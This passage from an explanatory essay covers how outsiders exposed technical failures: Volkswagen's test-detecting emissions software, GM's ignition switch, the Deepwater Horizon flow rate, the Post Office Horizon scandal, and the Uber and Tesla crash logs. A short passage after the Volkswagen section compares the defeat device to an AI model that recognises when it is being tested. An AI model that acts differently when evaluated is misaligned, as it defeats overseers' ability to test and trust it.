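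The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September describing a software "switch" that used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect whether the car was being tested. During a test, the car's settings kept NOx within the legal limit, but at other times they let it rise to 10 to 40 times that limit.

CAFEE's slides fairly credit the ICCT with initiating the work, the university with investigating, and CARB with having "carried the torch". Work under a $69,000 contract had exposed a scheme covering about 590,000 US vehicles, for which Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. But the discrepancy the university measured might have remained unexplained if no regulator had been able to withhold approval.

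### Finding the switch in the software

Volkswagen's admission gave the public few technical details. In the 2017 paper *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues in Germany and California looked for the switch in the cars' software. They studied the engine control unit, a computer that reads the car's sensors and controls functions such as fuel injection and exhaust treatment. The German supplier Bosch made the unit and wrote its program. Each carmaker then adapted the program to its own models by setting numbers that Bosch had left adjustable.

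The researchers worked from copies of the firmware, the program stored in the unit. They also had Bosch's "function sheets", diagrams that specify what each part of the program does and name its variables. Bosch does not normally publish these, but many circulate among car enthusiasts who alter their engines' software for better performance, and the researchers got theirs from enthusiasts' websites. They could not be certain that the sheets were genuine, though all carried Bosch's copyright notice and none showed signs of tampering.

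The switch relied heavily on time and distance. An official test sets the car's speed at every moment, and therefore how far it should have travelled by then. In the main US test, for example, a car covers 17.77 kilometres in 1,877 seconds. A driver in ordinary traffic would be very unlikely to match the whole record of distance against time. The software could therefore compare the car's progress with that of known tests and, if it matched none of them, treat the car as being on the road and relax the emission controls.

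With the emission controls relaxed on the road, the car could burn less fuel and wear out its soot filter more slowly. Cleaning a NOx trap uses extra fuel and produces more soot. Another control, which feeds some exhaust back into the engine, also cuts NOx but increases soot. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the company needed it to last 120,000.

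After finding the switch by hand, the researchers wrote CurveDiff, a program that searches for it automatically. They analysed 926 firmware images spanning eight years and found 406 potential defeat devices. jmason.ie's *How they did it* (2017), a blog post that extracts some of the paper's results, reports that 333 of the 406 had at least one active test profile. In the other 73, the code was apparently present but not set to recognise any test. Finding the code in a car therefore does not prove that the code was used to cheat, so an investigator must also check the carmaker's settings.

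The same extract describes firmware for the Passat, dated 3 December 2014, that added a check on the angle of the steering wheel. A car being tested on rollers is not steered, so a still steering wheel is good evidence of a test. Volkswagen improved its test detection in the same month that it announced the recall. According to The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016), US prosecutors also alleged that the company updated the cheating software in 2014 and hid this from both regulators.

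The firmware study explained how a car could pass in the laboratory and fail on the road, which the road tests could not do. But the road tests measured how much NOx left the exhaust pipe, which cannot be determined from code alone. The researchers also confirmed the switch's effect automatically for only one part of the emission controls.

Company insiders and their records revealed who had ordered the cheating and why, which neither method could establish. In a statement of facts agreed with the Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realised in about 2006 that they could not design a diesel that both met the new US limit and attracted enough buyers. A separate plea agreement between the Justice Department and IAV, an engineering contractor, traces the switch to a change to an existing "acoustic function" in November 2006. It also describes how engineers from both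 companies drove cars in the United States to check that the cheating worked, testing the same difference that the West Virginia team later discovered.

Contag and colleagues also found a device in the Fiat 500X, which was simpler than Volkswagen's and based on a timer. They believed they were the first to identify it publicly. European authorities were already investigating Fiat Chrysler because its cars had done much worse on the road than in official tests. Here the firmware study came before any admission by the carmaker, so it could challenge the official account as well as explain it.

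A laboratory test that follows a published pattern can hardly ever expose software designed to recognise that pattern. Tests of an AI model that could tell when it was being tested would have the same problem. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*. After Volkswagen's admission, CARB told manufacturers it would begin using enhanced procedures to test modern diesel cars.

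### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2010 Brooke Melton died in a crash after the engine of her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt suddenly shut off. Her family sued General Motors (GM), and their lawyer hired an engineer, Mark Hood, to find out why the engine had stopped.

Hood examined the ignition switch. Inside it, a spring pushes a small plunger against a series of notches. This mechanism, called a detent, holds the key in position and makes it click as it turns. If the detent is too weak, a knock can turn the key from "run" to "accessory", which shuts off the engine.

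Hood photographed, X-rayed and dismantled the switch, but at first he could not explain the failure. According to NSPE, a professional society for engineers, he collected more switches from wrecked 2005 to 2008 Cobalts in salvage yards and measured how much force each one took to turn. Comparing them helped him judge whether Melton's switch was unusual.

The decisive part was a replacement switch that Hood bought from a GM dealer for $30. *An Engineer's Eureka Moment With a GM Flaw*, theodp's summary of press coverage on the technology site Slashdot, reports that it had the same part number as the old one, 10392423, but a longer plunger. The plunger was 10.6 millimetres long in the 2005 switch and 12.2 in the replacement, according to exhibits from Hood's firm, McSwain Engineering's *General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014). The exhibits also show that turning the key out of "run" took 9.24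 newton-centimetres of torque (twisting force) in the old switch and 17.57 in the new one, nearly twice as much.

The replacement switch had a longer plunger and a spring of a different diameter. Wear might explain why the old switch was weak, but not these differences. Somebody had redesigned the part without changing its number, although GM's policy reportedly required a new number whenever a design changed.

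In April 2013 the family's lawyer questioned Raymond DeGiorgio, GM's lead engineer for the switch, under oath. DeGiorgio agreed that the two switches looked different but could not say why. "We certainly did not approve a detent plunger switch change," he said, in testimony that Ohio Lemon Law's *General Motor's Ignition Switch Nightmare* (2014) quotes from a newspaper. But he had signed off on the change himself in 2006. International Business Times reports that he later told investigators he had forgotten.

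GM's own staff had come close to the answer years earlier. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes the findings of Anton Valukas, a lawyer who led an inquiry for the company. A GM investigator had noticed that airbag failures in these cars stopped after the 2007 model year, and wondered whether someone had changed the switch. Asked in 2009, DeGiorgio denied that anyone had, and the unchanged part number seemed to confirm this. Valukas concluded that the part number had kept GM's investigators from learning the truth for years.

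Hood had far less information than these investigators, but he compared the two parts side by side, while they relied on a colleague's memory and a parts record that were both wrong. Although one side was paying him, any other engineer could have bought the same replacement and checked his measurements.

The comparison proved that the switch had changed and suggested a mechanism, since a detent that takes half as much force to overcome will slip more easily. It could not show what had moved Melton's key on the day of the crash, who had approved the new design, or whether DeGiorgio had lied or forgotten. GM's documents showed who had approved the design. They also showed that the company had rejected the stronger switch in 2005 as "not an acceptable business case", according to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), although it cost less than a dollar more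 per car, plus $400,000 for new tooling.

### The Deepwater Horizon oil flow

On 20 April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil began to pour from the well beneath it. State of the Planet's *Study Affirms Gulf Oil Spill's Vastness* (2010) reports that officials initially claimed nobody could measure the flow, then estimated it at 1,000 barrels a day, and later at 5,000. BP's chief operating officer, Doug Suttles, at first supported the 1,000-barrel estimate, according to Vision Systems Design's *Particle image velocimetry predicts Gulf oil spill much worse than initial estimates* (2010).

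The flow rate mattered because the emergency response had to match the size of the leak and because it affected BP's legal liability. BP maintained that video of the leak could not provide a reliable measurement. A news report quoted in the forum thread *Gulf Oil Spill Velocimetry-Based Flow Rate Estimate* said that scientists disagreed with BP and already had several proven ways to make such a measurement.

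Steven Wereley, a mechanical engineer at Purdue University, had spent 18 years measuring flows from images and had no connection to the oil industry. On 13 May a journalist from the US broadcaster NPR told him that BP had released a video of the leak, and he estimated the flow rate the same day. *Oil Flow Rate Analysis* (Wereley, 2010), his slides for Congress, outlines the method, which is called particle image velocimetry.

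The method tracks small features, such as the swirls at the edge of the jet, from one video frame to a later one. A computer measures how many pixels they have moved. An object of known size in the picture, such as the pipe, converts pixels into metres, and dividing by the time between the frames gives a speed. The flow of oil is then:

oil flow = average speed × area of the opening × share of the jet that is oil

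Wereley's central estimate was 70,000 barrels of oil a day, or about 0.13 cubic metres a second. He gave a range of 56,000 to 84,000 barrels a day, or 20 percent either way.

An error in any of the three quantities changes the estimate in the same proportion. Wereley tracked a feature by eye and found that it moved 11.7 pixels, while the computer's figure was 10.2, a difference that alone would change the estimate by about 13 percent. The method can be accurate to within 1 percent in a laboratory, but it normally tracks particles inside a transparent fluid, and this video showed only the outside of a dark jet. The video was also a compressed copy of a screen recording. The jet contained gas as well as oil, and Wereley wanted longer videos to work out the proportions.

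These problems made the exact figure uncertain, but they were unlikely to explain why Wereley's central estimate was 14 times the official 5,000 barrels a day. Eugene Chiang at the University of California, Berkeley, and Timothy Crone at Columbia University also analysed the video, and each estimated 20,000 to 100,000 barrels a day. Chiang said his figure was only an order-of-magnitude estimate, which was enough to reject 5,000.

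In a later talk, *Measuring Disaster*, Wereley describes how these calculations made the flow rate a public issue. The government appointed him to its Flow Rate Technical Group, whose plume team used the same method. The team's report, *Deepwater Horizon Release Estimate of Rate by PIV*, calls the method "difficult in practice" but "simple in principle". APS News, published by the American Physical Society, gives a standard deviation of about 6,250 barrels a day for the group's estimate of the flow before 3 June, when BP cut the damaged pipe. That figure describes the scatter among measurements and would not reveal a mistake they all shared, such as a wrong assumption about the amount of gas.

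The official estimate rose to between 12,000 and 19,000 barrels a day. National Geographic's *How Gulf Spill Estimates Got It So Wrong* reports that the government eventually concluded the well had released about 62,000 barrels a day at first and 53,000 by the time BP capped it, or nearly 5 million barrels in all. Wereley had joined the government's group by then, so its figure was not a wholly independent check on his. Researchers led by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution provided better support. They measured the jet's speed with sonar instead of video and estimated about 57,000 barrels a day.

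| Estimate | Method | Barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| Early official figures | not based on video of the leak | 1,000, then 5,000 |
| Chiang; Crone | released video | 20,000 to 100,000 |
| Wereley | released video | 56,000 to 84,000 |
| Woods Hole | sonar | about 57,000 |
| Final government figure | combined work of government scientists | 62,000, falling to 53,000 |

In 2015 the federal court deciding BP's penalties found that about 4 million barrels had left the well, a fifth less than the government's total. That is an average of about 46,000 barrels a day over 87 days, which is below the bottom of Wereley's range, so he had probably overestimated the flow. But he was right that the official figure of 5,000 barrels a day was far too low. At that rate 435,000 barrels would have escaped, about a ninth of what the court found.

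### What the video made possible

The Volkswagen and GM investigators could choose what to test. The West Virginia team could rent a different Jetta if it doubted the first, and Hood could visit another salvage yard. But Wereley could measure only what BP had filmed and chosen to release. He made his first estimate more than three weeks after the explosion, although the measurement took less than a day.

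Without BP's help, outsiders could study only the oil on the surface. Ian MacDonald, an oceanographer at Florida State University, used the surface oil to estimate a flow of 25,000 barrels a day. This was already five times the official figure, but a surface estimate misses any oil that stays deep underwater, and BP was using chemicals to break up the oil at the leak. The video allowed outsiders to measure the jet before the oil spread.

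Wereley told Congress that BP should have many high-quality recordings, and asked the company for more openness and better footage. Longer videos later improved the estimates. Crone and his colleague Maya Tolstoy used video to calculate a flow of about 56,000 barrels a day before BP cut the pipe and 68,000 afterward, according to The Engineer's *Questions raised over volume of leaked BP oil*. The government's figures show a steady decline instead, so the scientists still disagreed about how the flow had changed. Wereley put more than 160 hours of the footage on a public website, where others could repeat the measurements.

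## Recovering the records of a failure

Some failures cannot be reproduced. A fatal crash depends on where a car and a person were at a particular second, and the car's software may change several times before anyone investigates. An accounting error may depend on a network fault that happened years earlier and lasted a few minutes. Even with a perfect copy of the program, an investigator would need its inputs and the state of its memory at the time, which survive only if the system recorded them as it ran.

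The organisation that ran the system usually holds the only complete log. It can read the log before making a statement, while outsiders have to argue from what they saw. If it says the log shows no fault, or that no log exists, a court or police force has little evidence to contradict it. The British Post Office had this advantage for nearly 20 years. After two American car crashes, the logs became available sooner, in one case because a federal agency investigated and in the other because the police had kept part of the wrecked car.

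### The Post Office and Horizon

From 1999 the Post Office moved its branches onto Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and maintained. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, recorded each transaction at the counter and regularly checked their cash against Horizon's total. When the cash was short, the Post Office generally demanded that they pay the difference. Prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, obtained more than 900 convictions that relied on Horizon's figures.

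The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust and that nobody outside a branch could alter its accounts. If both claims were true, a shortfall could come only from a mistake or theft in the branch.

Subpostmasters could hardly test either claim, because Fujitsu held the full transaction records and the records of software faults. From 2000, courts in England and Wales also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, repeatedly called the helpline in early 2004 about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for roughly £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer, so he represented himself, and the High Court ruled against him in 2007. He also had to pay about £321,000 towards the Post Office's costs, which bankrupted him.

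Even a partial log could help an outsider investigate a failure. In a dispute over a branch in Cleveleys, Lancashire, the computer expert Jason Coyne read the branch's record of calls to the Horizon helpdesk. He reported in 2004 that most of the calls concerned genuine system faults and that the installation was defective. The Post Office settled, so no court ruled on his findings.

In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters, including Castleton and Alan Bates, who all had shortfalls they could not explain. The magazine had no access to Horizon's records and could not determine what had gone wrong in any branch. But its article showed that the Post Office had falsely told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having such trouble. Bates and others formed a campaign group later that year.

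The Post Office hired the forensic accounting firm Second Sight in 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament. In its interim report of July 2013, Second Sight said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. It also disclosed two bugs that had affected 76 branches, both of which the Post Office had told it about. The Post Office emphasised the finding of no system-wide problems. Second Sight became more critical as it examined individual cases, but the Post Office refused it access to its prosecution files and ended its contract in 2015. Although Second Sight was an outside firm, the Post Office paid it and chose which of its records the firm saw.

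### The fight over the known error log

Bates and 554 other subpostmasters sued. Their lawyers asked for Fujitsu's known error log, a database in which support staff described problems with Horizon and how to deal with them. The Post Office resisted, arguing that the log was irrelevant, that it dealt with minor matters, and that it belonged to Fujitsu and was outside the Post Office's control. Its barrister called the log "a red herring". The claimants eventually obtained it, along with Fujitsu's tickets for individual incidents. After the trial ended, the Post Office disclosed thousands more documents from the log, mostly earlier versions of entries.

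Coyne, now the claimants' expert, searched these records for faults that had changed branch accounts. In one case, a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, was transferring £8,000 in cash to another branch. The screen did not clear when she pressed "enter", so she pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, leaving her accounts £24,000 short. Someone looking only at the totals would have seen missing money, but the incident records showed the repeated entries and that the same thing had happened at other branches for years.

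Another bug caused what Fujitsu called a "receipts and payments mismatch". If a subpostmaster took certain steps while closing the accounts, a discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but remained in the central records. Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed the bug in 2010, and their notes survive. They considered having Fujitsu write a correcting entry into the branch's accounts, but feared this would lead to questions about tampering. They also worried about the effect on court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. That October a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmistress in Surrey whose defence had challenged Horizon without knowing about these discussions.

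Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer turned whistleblower, supported the claim about remote access. He said that he and his colleagues had regularly changed branch data from Fujitsu's offices. The Post Office denied that this was possible, then withdrew its denial in stages during the litigation. Fujitsu's own records and witnesses confirmed the main part of Roll's account, so the court did not have to depend on his memory.

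The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, compared the estimated effect of the known bugs with the millions of monthly accounts that branches had produced, and concluded that bugs could explain only a tiny part of the claimants' losses. His conclusion depended on assumptions about how often faults occurred and how many went unnoticed, a weakness similar to that of Intel's argument that a Pentium would rarely divide wrongly. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, rejected Worden's figures. The two experts did agree that they had strong evidence of between 12 and 29 distinct bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts.

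The High Court of Justice's *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (16 December 2019) overturned both of the Post Office's claims. Fraser found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust". Its 2010 replacement was somewhat better but still had many bugs, and only the version introduced in 2017 was much more reliable. Fujitsu could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and in the original system some of these looked as if someone in the branch had made them. Fraser compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to claiming the earth is flat. An appendix, the *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, lists each bug and the years it affected branches.

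Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) conclude in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that a party should advance "a realistic case" supported by careful evidence. They were the claimants' barristers and had an interest in presenting the result this way, but the judge criticised the Post Office's evidence at least as harshly as they do.

Fraser decided what Horizon could do, but not which bug, if any, had caused each claimant's shortfall. The parties settled before any trial on that question, and nobody may ever know the answer for many branches. The Court of Appeal and Parliament did not need a reconstruction of each branch's accounts to quash convictions. The court quashed 39 in 2021, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

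In July 2025, a public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report, which deals mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. Williams found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could produce false shortfalls, but that the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found a real possibility that at least 13 people had killed themselves as a result. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) covers about 100 prosecutions for benefits fraud that a government department brought with the Post Office's support.

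### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The police gave the first explanation, but they based it on Uber's recordings. According to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*, Chief Sylvia Moir watched footage from the car's outside cameras and told a newspaper the next day that the crash would have been hard to avoid "in any kind of mode (autonomous or human-driven)", because Herzberg "came from the shadows". A day later she told another newspaper that it was "unavoidable".

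The police then released the video. The road looks almost black, and Herzberg comes into view about two seconds before the car hits her. Fortune (2018) noted that she seemed to be in the middle of the road by then, which did not fit the suggestion that she had suddenly stepped out. People who knew the road were suspicious of the darkness, and several filmed the same stretch at night and posted videos showing a well-lit street. Phoenix New Times filmed it with a GoPro about a week after the crash and also found more light than in Uber's video.

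These recordings gave good reason to distrust Moir's conclusion, but they could not show what Vasquez would have seen, because cameras adjust to darkness differently and can make a street look brighter or darker than it is. Settling the point took measurements at the scene. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer drove the car towards a colleague in dark clothes who was holding a bicycle, and could see her when the car was 637 feet from the point of impact. The officer's task was easier than Vasquez's, because the officer was driving at 5 miles an hour and knew what to look for.

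A consultant's 2019 lighting study for the police found that a driver with legally adequate eyesight could have recognised a person crossing from 1,700 feet away, even without headlights, according to Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019). Other evidence suggests that figure is too high. The study concluded that all the street lamps had been working on the night of the crash, but police at the scene had found one of the six nearby out of order. Visual Expert, a site on human vision, notes that Herzberg wore a dark top and that her red bicycle, which had no side reflectors, would have been hard to see in dim light. But even a third of the study's distance would have given an attentive driver more than eight seconds to react at the car's speed. By the time of the study, the police had abandoned their chief's view and called the crash "entirely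 avoidable".

The study's authors could not explain why Uber's video was so underexposed. Nothing in the evidence shows that Uber darkened it deliberately.

### What only the car's log could show

The residents had challenged the claim that no human could have avoided Herzberg, but they could not tell why the car, whose sensors do not need street lighting, had failed to avoid her. Because the car had kept going, many observers assumed that it had not detected her. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* set out three ways in which the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, might have failed, but warned that any conclusion was speculative without more data. It also used a Google Street View image to question the reported speed limit of 35 miles an hour. The limit was actually 45, and outsiders could correct this part of the official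 account because anyone could photograph the evidence.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. In May 2018 its preliminary report said that the sensors had observed Herzberg about six seconds before impact, as Bloomberg's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) recounts. The final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), puts the first detection at 5.6 seconds, when the car was about 350 feet away, and gives the system's changing interpretation of what it had detected:

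| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | staying still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | staying still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and unknown object | switching between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | staying still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
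| 1.5 | unknown object | staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The lidar had worked, but the software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore repeatedly lost the position data needed to predict Herzberg's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

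The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, to avoid braking hard at false alarms. After that second it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent this one, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel almost at the moment of the collision and braked after it.

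Other records contradicted Vasquez's account. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that controlled the self-driving system, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. Streaming companies' records showed that a television programme had been streaming to her phone throughout the trip. The inward-facing camera showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that her distraction was the probable cause, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and driver supervision had contributed. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

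Volvo and Uber also used the log to simulate how different systems would have handled the crash. Volvo tested its own emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her walk and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and found that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the logged positions and speeds at least limited what the companies could assume about the crash itself.

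The NTSB's investigators depended on Uber for most of the records. Uber supplied the dataset and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The investigators compared Uber's record of the car's movements with data from Volvo's own control modules, and the two agreed. But the modules held only 8 to 15 seconds of data and nothing about how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the investigators had no second record to check Uber's account of the classifications against.

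### The data from Key Largo

Tesla blamed the 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, entirely on the driver, George McGee, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. The company said the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" (Condon and Krisher, 2025, *Tesla’s Autopilot trial will rule whether EV that killed a stargazing student*). The best evidence of what Autopilot had done was a snapshot of data from the collision, which was missing.

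Tesla's explanations for the missing snapshot did not hold up well. Thadani and Siddiqui report that the technician who met the police investigator swore he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, where the snapshot was stored. Tesla later acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during that visit, and withdrew his testimony because other evidence contradicted it.

The car had "unlinked" its own copy of the snapshot after uploading it. On most computers, deleting a file this way removes the reference to it and frees the space for reuse, but leaves the contents in place until something overwrites them. Turning the computer on therefore risked losing the file, because an automatic software update might have written over it. Tesla proposed turning the computer on to find out what it held. Greentheonly, the hacker advising the plaintiffs, objected that he would recommend the same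 thing if he wanted the evidence destroyed.

The two sides agreed instead that he could work from a forensic copy, a duplicate of everything in the computer's memory, including the space marked as free. He opened it in a Starbucks near Miami airport and found the key data within minutes. Todd Poses, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said Tesla found the same data on its own servers shortly afterwards (Tollefson, 2025, *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case*). He remains sceptical of that explanation.

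Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, admitted that the company had been "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. He called the episode "the most ridiculous perfect storm you've ever heard". He also argued that Tesla had no motive to hide the data, because it helped the company's case. This is a fair point about motive, but Tesla could not have known that the data would help if it did not know what the file contained.

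The snapshot showed what the car had detected and the path it had planned, which ran straight through the couple's parked vehicle. Insurance Journal (2026) gives the car's speed as about 62 miles an hour. At that speed, it would cover the 170 feet from its first detection in about 1.9 seconds, and the 116 feet from its detection of the pedestrian in about 1.3 seconds. The data undermined Tesla's claim that Autopilot had nothing to do with the crash, but it did not show that a warning at the time of detection would have saved anyone. The plaintiffs' case also rested on the lack of an earlier warning that the road was ending, and on Tesla's decision to let drivers use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for.

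The jury awarded $243 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks this down into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla says it would owe only $172 million even if it lost every appeal. According to Michigan Public (2025), the two sides agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, but they disagree about which compensatory damages count. Tesla counts only its own share, about $43 million, which would reduce the punitive award to $129 million. The plaintiffs count the compensatory damages for the whole crash. If Tesla's $43 million is 33 percent of that total, the total is about $130 million, and the limit is well above the $200 million awarded.

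Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict and complained at length about the dispute over the data, which it called an "irrelevant issue". She refused in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects to the size of the punitive damages and to what it sees as a new duty to install non-standard safety features. The appeal is still pending, and a reversal on those grounds would not change the recovered data.

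### Four conditions for a usable record

Outsiders can reconstruct a failure from its records only if the system made a record, the record survived, a copy was outside the company's sole control, and someone could decode it.

A system's records depend on what its designers expected to need. Uber's car logged every change of classification because engineers were using the data to develop the software. The Volvo's factory systems, designed for ordinary driving, recorded nothing about detecting Herzberg because Uber had switched off the features that would have detected her. Fujitsu's known error log could contain only errors that somebody had noticed and written down, so a bug whose effects looked like a subpostmaster's carelessness might never have been entered.

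Whether records survive a failure is partly luck. In the Lauda Air crash, fire destroyed the flight recorder's tape but spared a chip in the engine's control unit. The snapshot in Key Largo survived because the Highway Patrol had kept the damaged computer in storage for five years and nobody had used it long enough to overwrite the file.

The Horizon case shows how important it is to have a copy of the records outside the company's control. Fujitsu had made and kept the relevant records, but subpostmasters could not get them without a court's help, and the courts had presumed that the computer was right. They got the log only after 555 people sued together. Similarly, AI developers normally store their agents' transcripts on their own servers, and outsiders have begun to seek court orders for chatbot logs. Even a copy outside the company's control may not be independent of the company. The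 NTSB had its own copy of Uber's data, but Uber had produced it.

Decoding is easy to overlook because the company usually offers to do it. The Highway Patrol's investigator had the Autopilot computer soon after the Key Largo crash, with the snapshot still stored on it, but he had to take it to Tesla because he could not read the snapshot himself.

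## When the outsider's reconstruction is wrong or proves too little

An outsider who makes a product fail disproves the maker's account only if the test was honest and its conditions matched those of the original failure. The fault it demonstrated must be the one that occurred, because most machines can fail in more than one way. An outsider who works from pictures or measurements must also have read them correctly. Fritz Hager's test of the Therac-25 met all these conditions, since he had the same machine, operator and error message. Well-known challenges to General Motors, Toyota and the US Army were weaker.

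### The truck fire on NBC

GM's full-size pickup trucks from 1973 to 1987 carried their fuel tanks outside the steel frame, where critics said a side collision could rupture them. On 17 November 1992, NBC's *Dateline* broadcast a report on the trucks. Time's *Where NBC Went Wrong* describes the report as 14 minutes of balanced debate followed by 57 seconds of crash film, in which a truck burst into flames. NBC's contractor, the Institute for Safety Analysis, had tested two trucks, and only one caught fire. The Christian Science Monitor's *NBC's Gaffe* points out that NBC also did not tell viewers about the model-rocket engines attached to the trucks to ignite any leaking fuel.

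GM was now the outsider, because it wanted to check someone else's test. It asked a court for the crash data. The contractor's lawyers replied that the head of the contracting firm had been working for NBC as a "news-gatherer", so the law protected his material as it would a journalist's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Sues Company That Performed Crash Tests* (1993).

After a tip, GM hired detectives and searched 22 junkyards for physical evidence. On 8 February 1993 its general counsel, Harry Pearce, spent about two hours presenting the evidence of the rocket engines at a press conference, which General Motors (1993) recorded. GM also sued NBC for defamation. The next day, NBC apologised on air and admitted using the devices to make sure that leaking fuel would burn. The Los Angeles Times' *NBC Admits It Rigged Crash, Settles GM Suit* reports that the two sides were still negotiating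 the wording five minutes before the broadcast. *The Libel Suit That Never Was*, by the media lawyer Goodale, says NBC also paid GM $2 million for the cost of its investigation.

The rocket engines under the truck may not have started the fire. NBC said it had not disclosed them because its consultants thought they had made no difference. Goodale (1993), in *Communications and Media Law*, recounts that the same consultants told law firms later investigating the programme that the fuel tank's cap had come off in the collision and a broken headlamp had lit the spilled fuel. But a test with igniters under the truck cannot show that the fuel would have burned without them. Even if the headlamp did light the fuel, a lost cap is a different failure from a ruptured tank.

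The retraction did not show that the trucks were safe. A few days before Pearce's press conference, a Georgia jury had awarded $105.2 million to the parents of a teenager who died when his GM pickup burned, though an appeal court later overturned the verdict. The US transportation secretary, Federico Peña, later said that the trucks posed an "unreasonable risk" of fire in side collisions. He dropped his attempt to force a recall after the Justice Department advised him that he could not win in court, according to WardsAuto's *Pena Throws in Towel on GM Truck Recall*. Because NBC's film was now worthless as evidence, the safety of the fuel tanks had to be judged from other sources, such as records of real crashes.

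### Toyota and the electronic throttle

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles because their accelerator pedals could stick or become trapped, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2011). Some drivers and lawyers suspected that the electronics could also make a car accelerate by itself, which Toyota denied.

In these cars, the accelerator pedal controls the engine electronically rather than by cable. Two sensors in the pedal each send a voltage to the engine computer, which opens the throttle to match. If the two voltages are inconsistent, the computer should record a fault code and limit the engine's power.

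In February 2010 David Gilbert, who taught automotive technology at Southern Illinois University, showed ABC News how to get past this check. He connected the wires of a Toyota Avalon's pedal to his own circuit and applied a voltage. The car surged forward, and its computer recorded no fault.

Toyota hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to study Gilbert's demonstration. Exponent (2010) concluded that he had done "little more than" connect three of the pedal's six wires to an engineered circuit. Toyota's *Televised "Unintended Acceleration" Staged With Virtual Remote Throttle Control* (2010) adds that he had to make his changes in a specific order, under conditions virtually impossible on the road. According to the Cars.com article *Toyota Rebuts Professor's Sudden-Acceleration Test Methods*, Toyota also showed that the same changes made other manufacturers' engines race. A weakness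 shared by many makes of car cannot by itself explain why complaints about Toyotas had risen.

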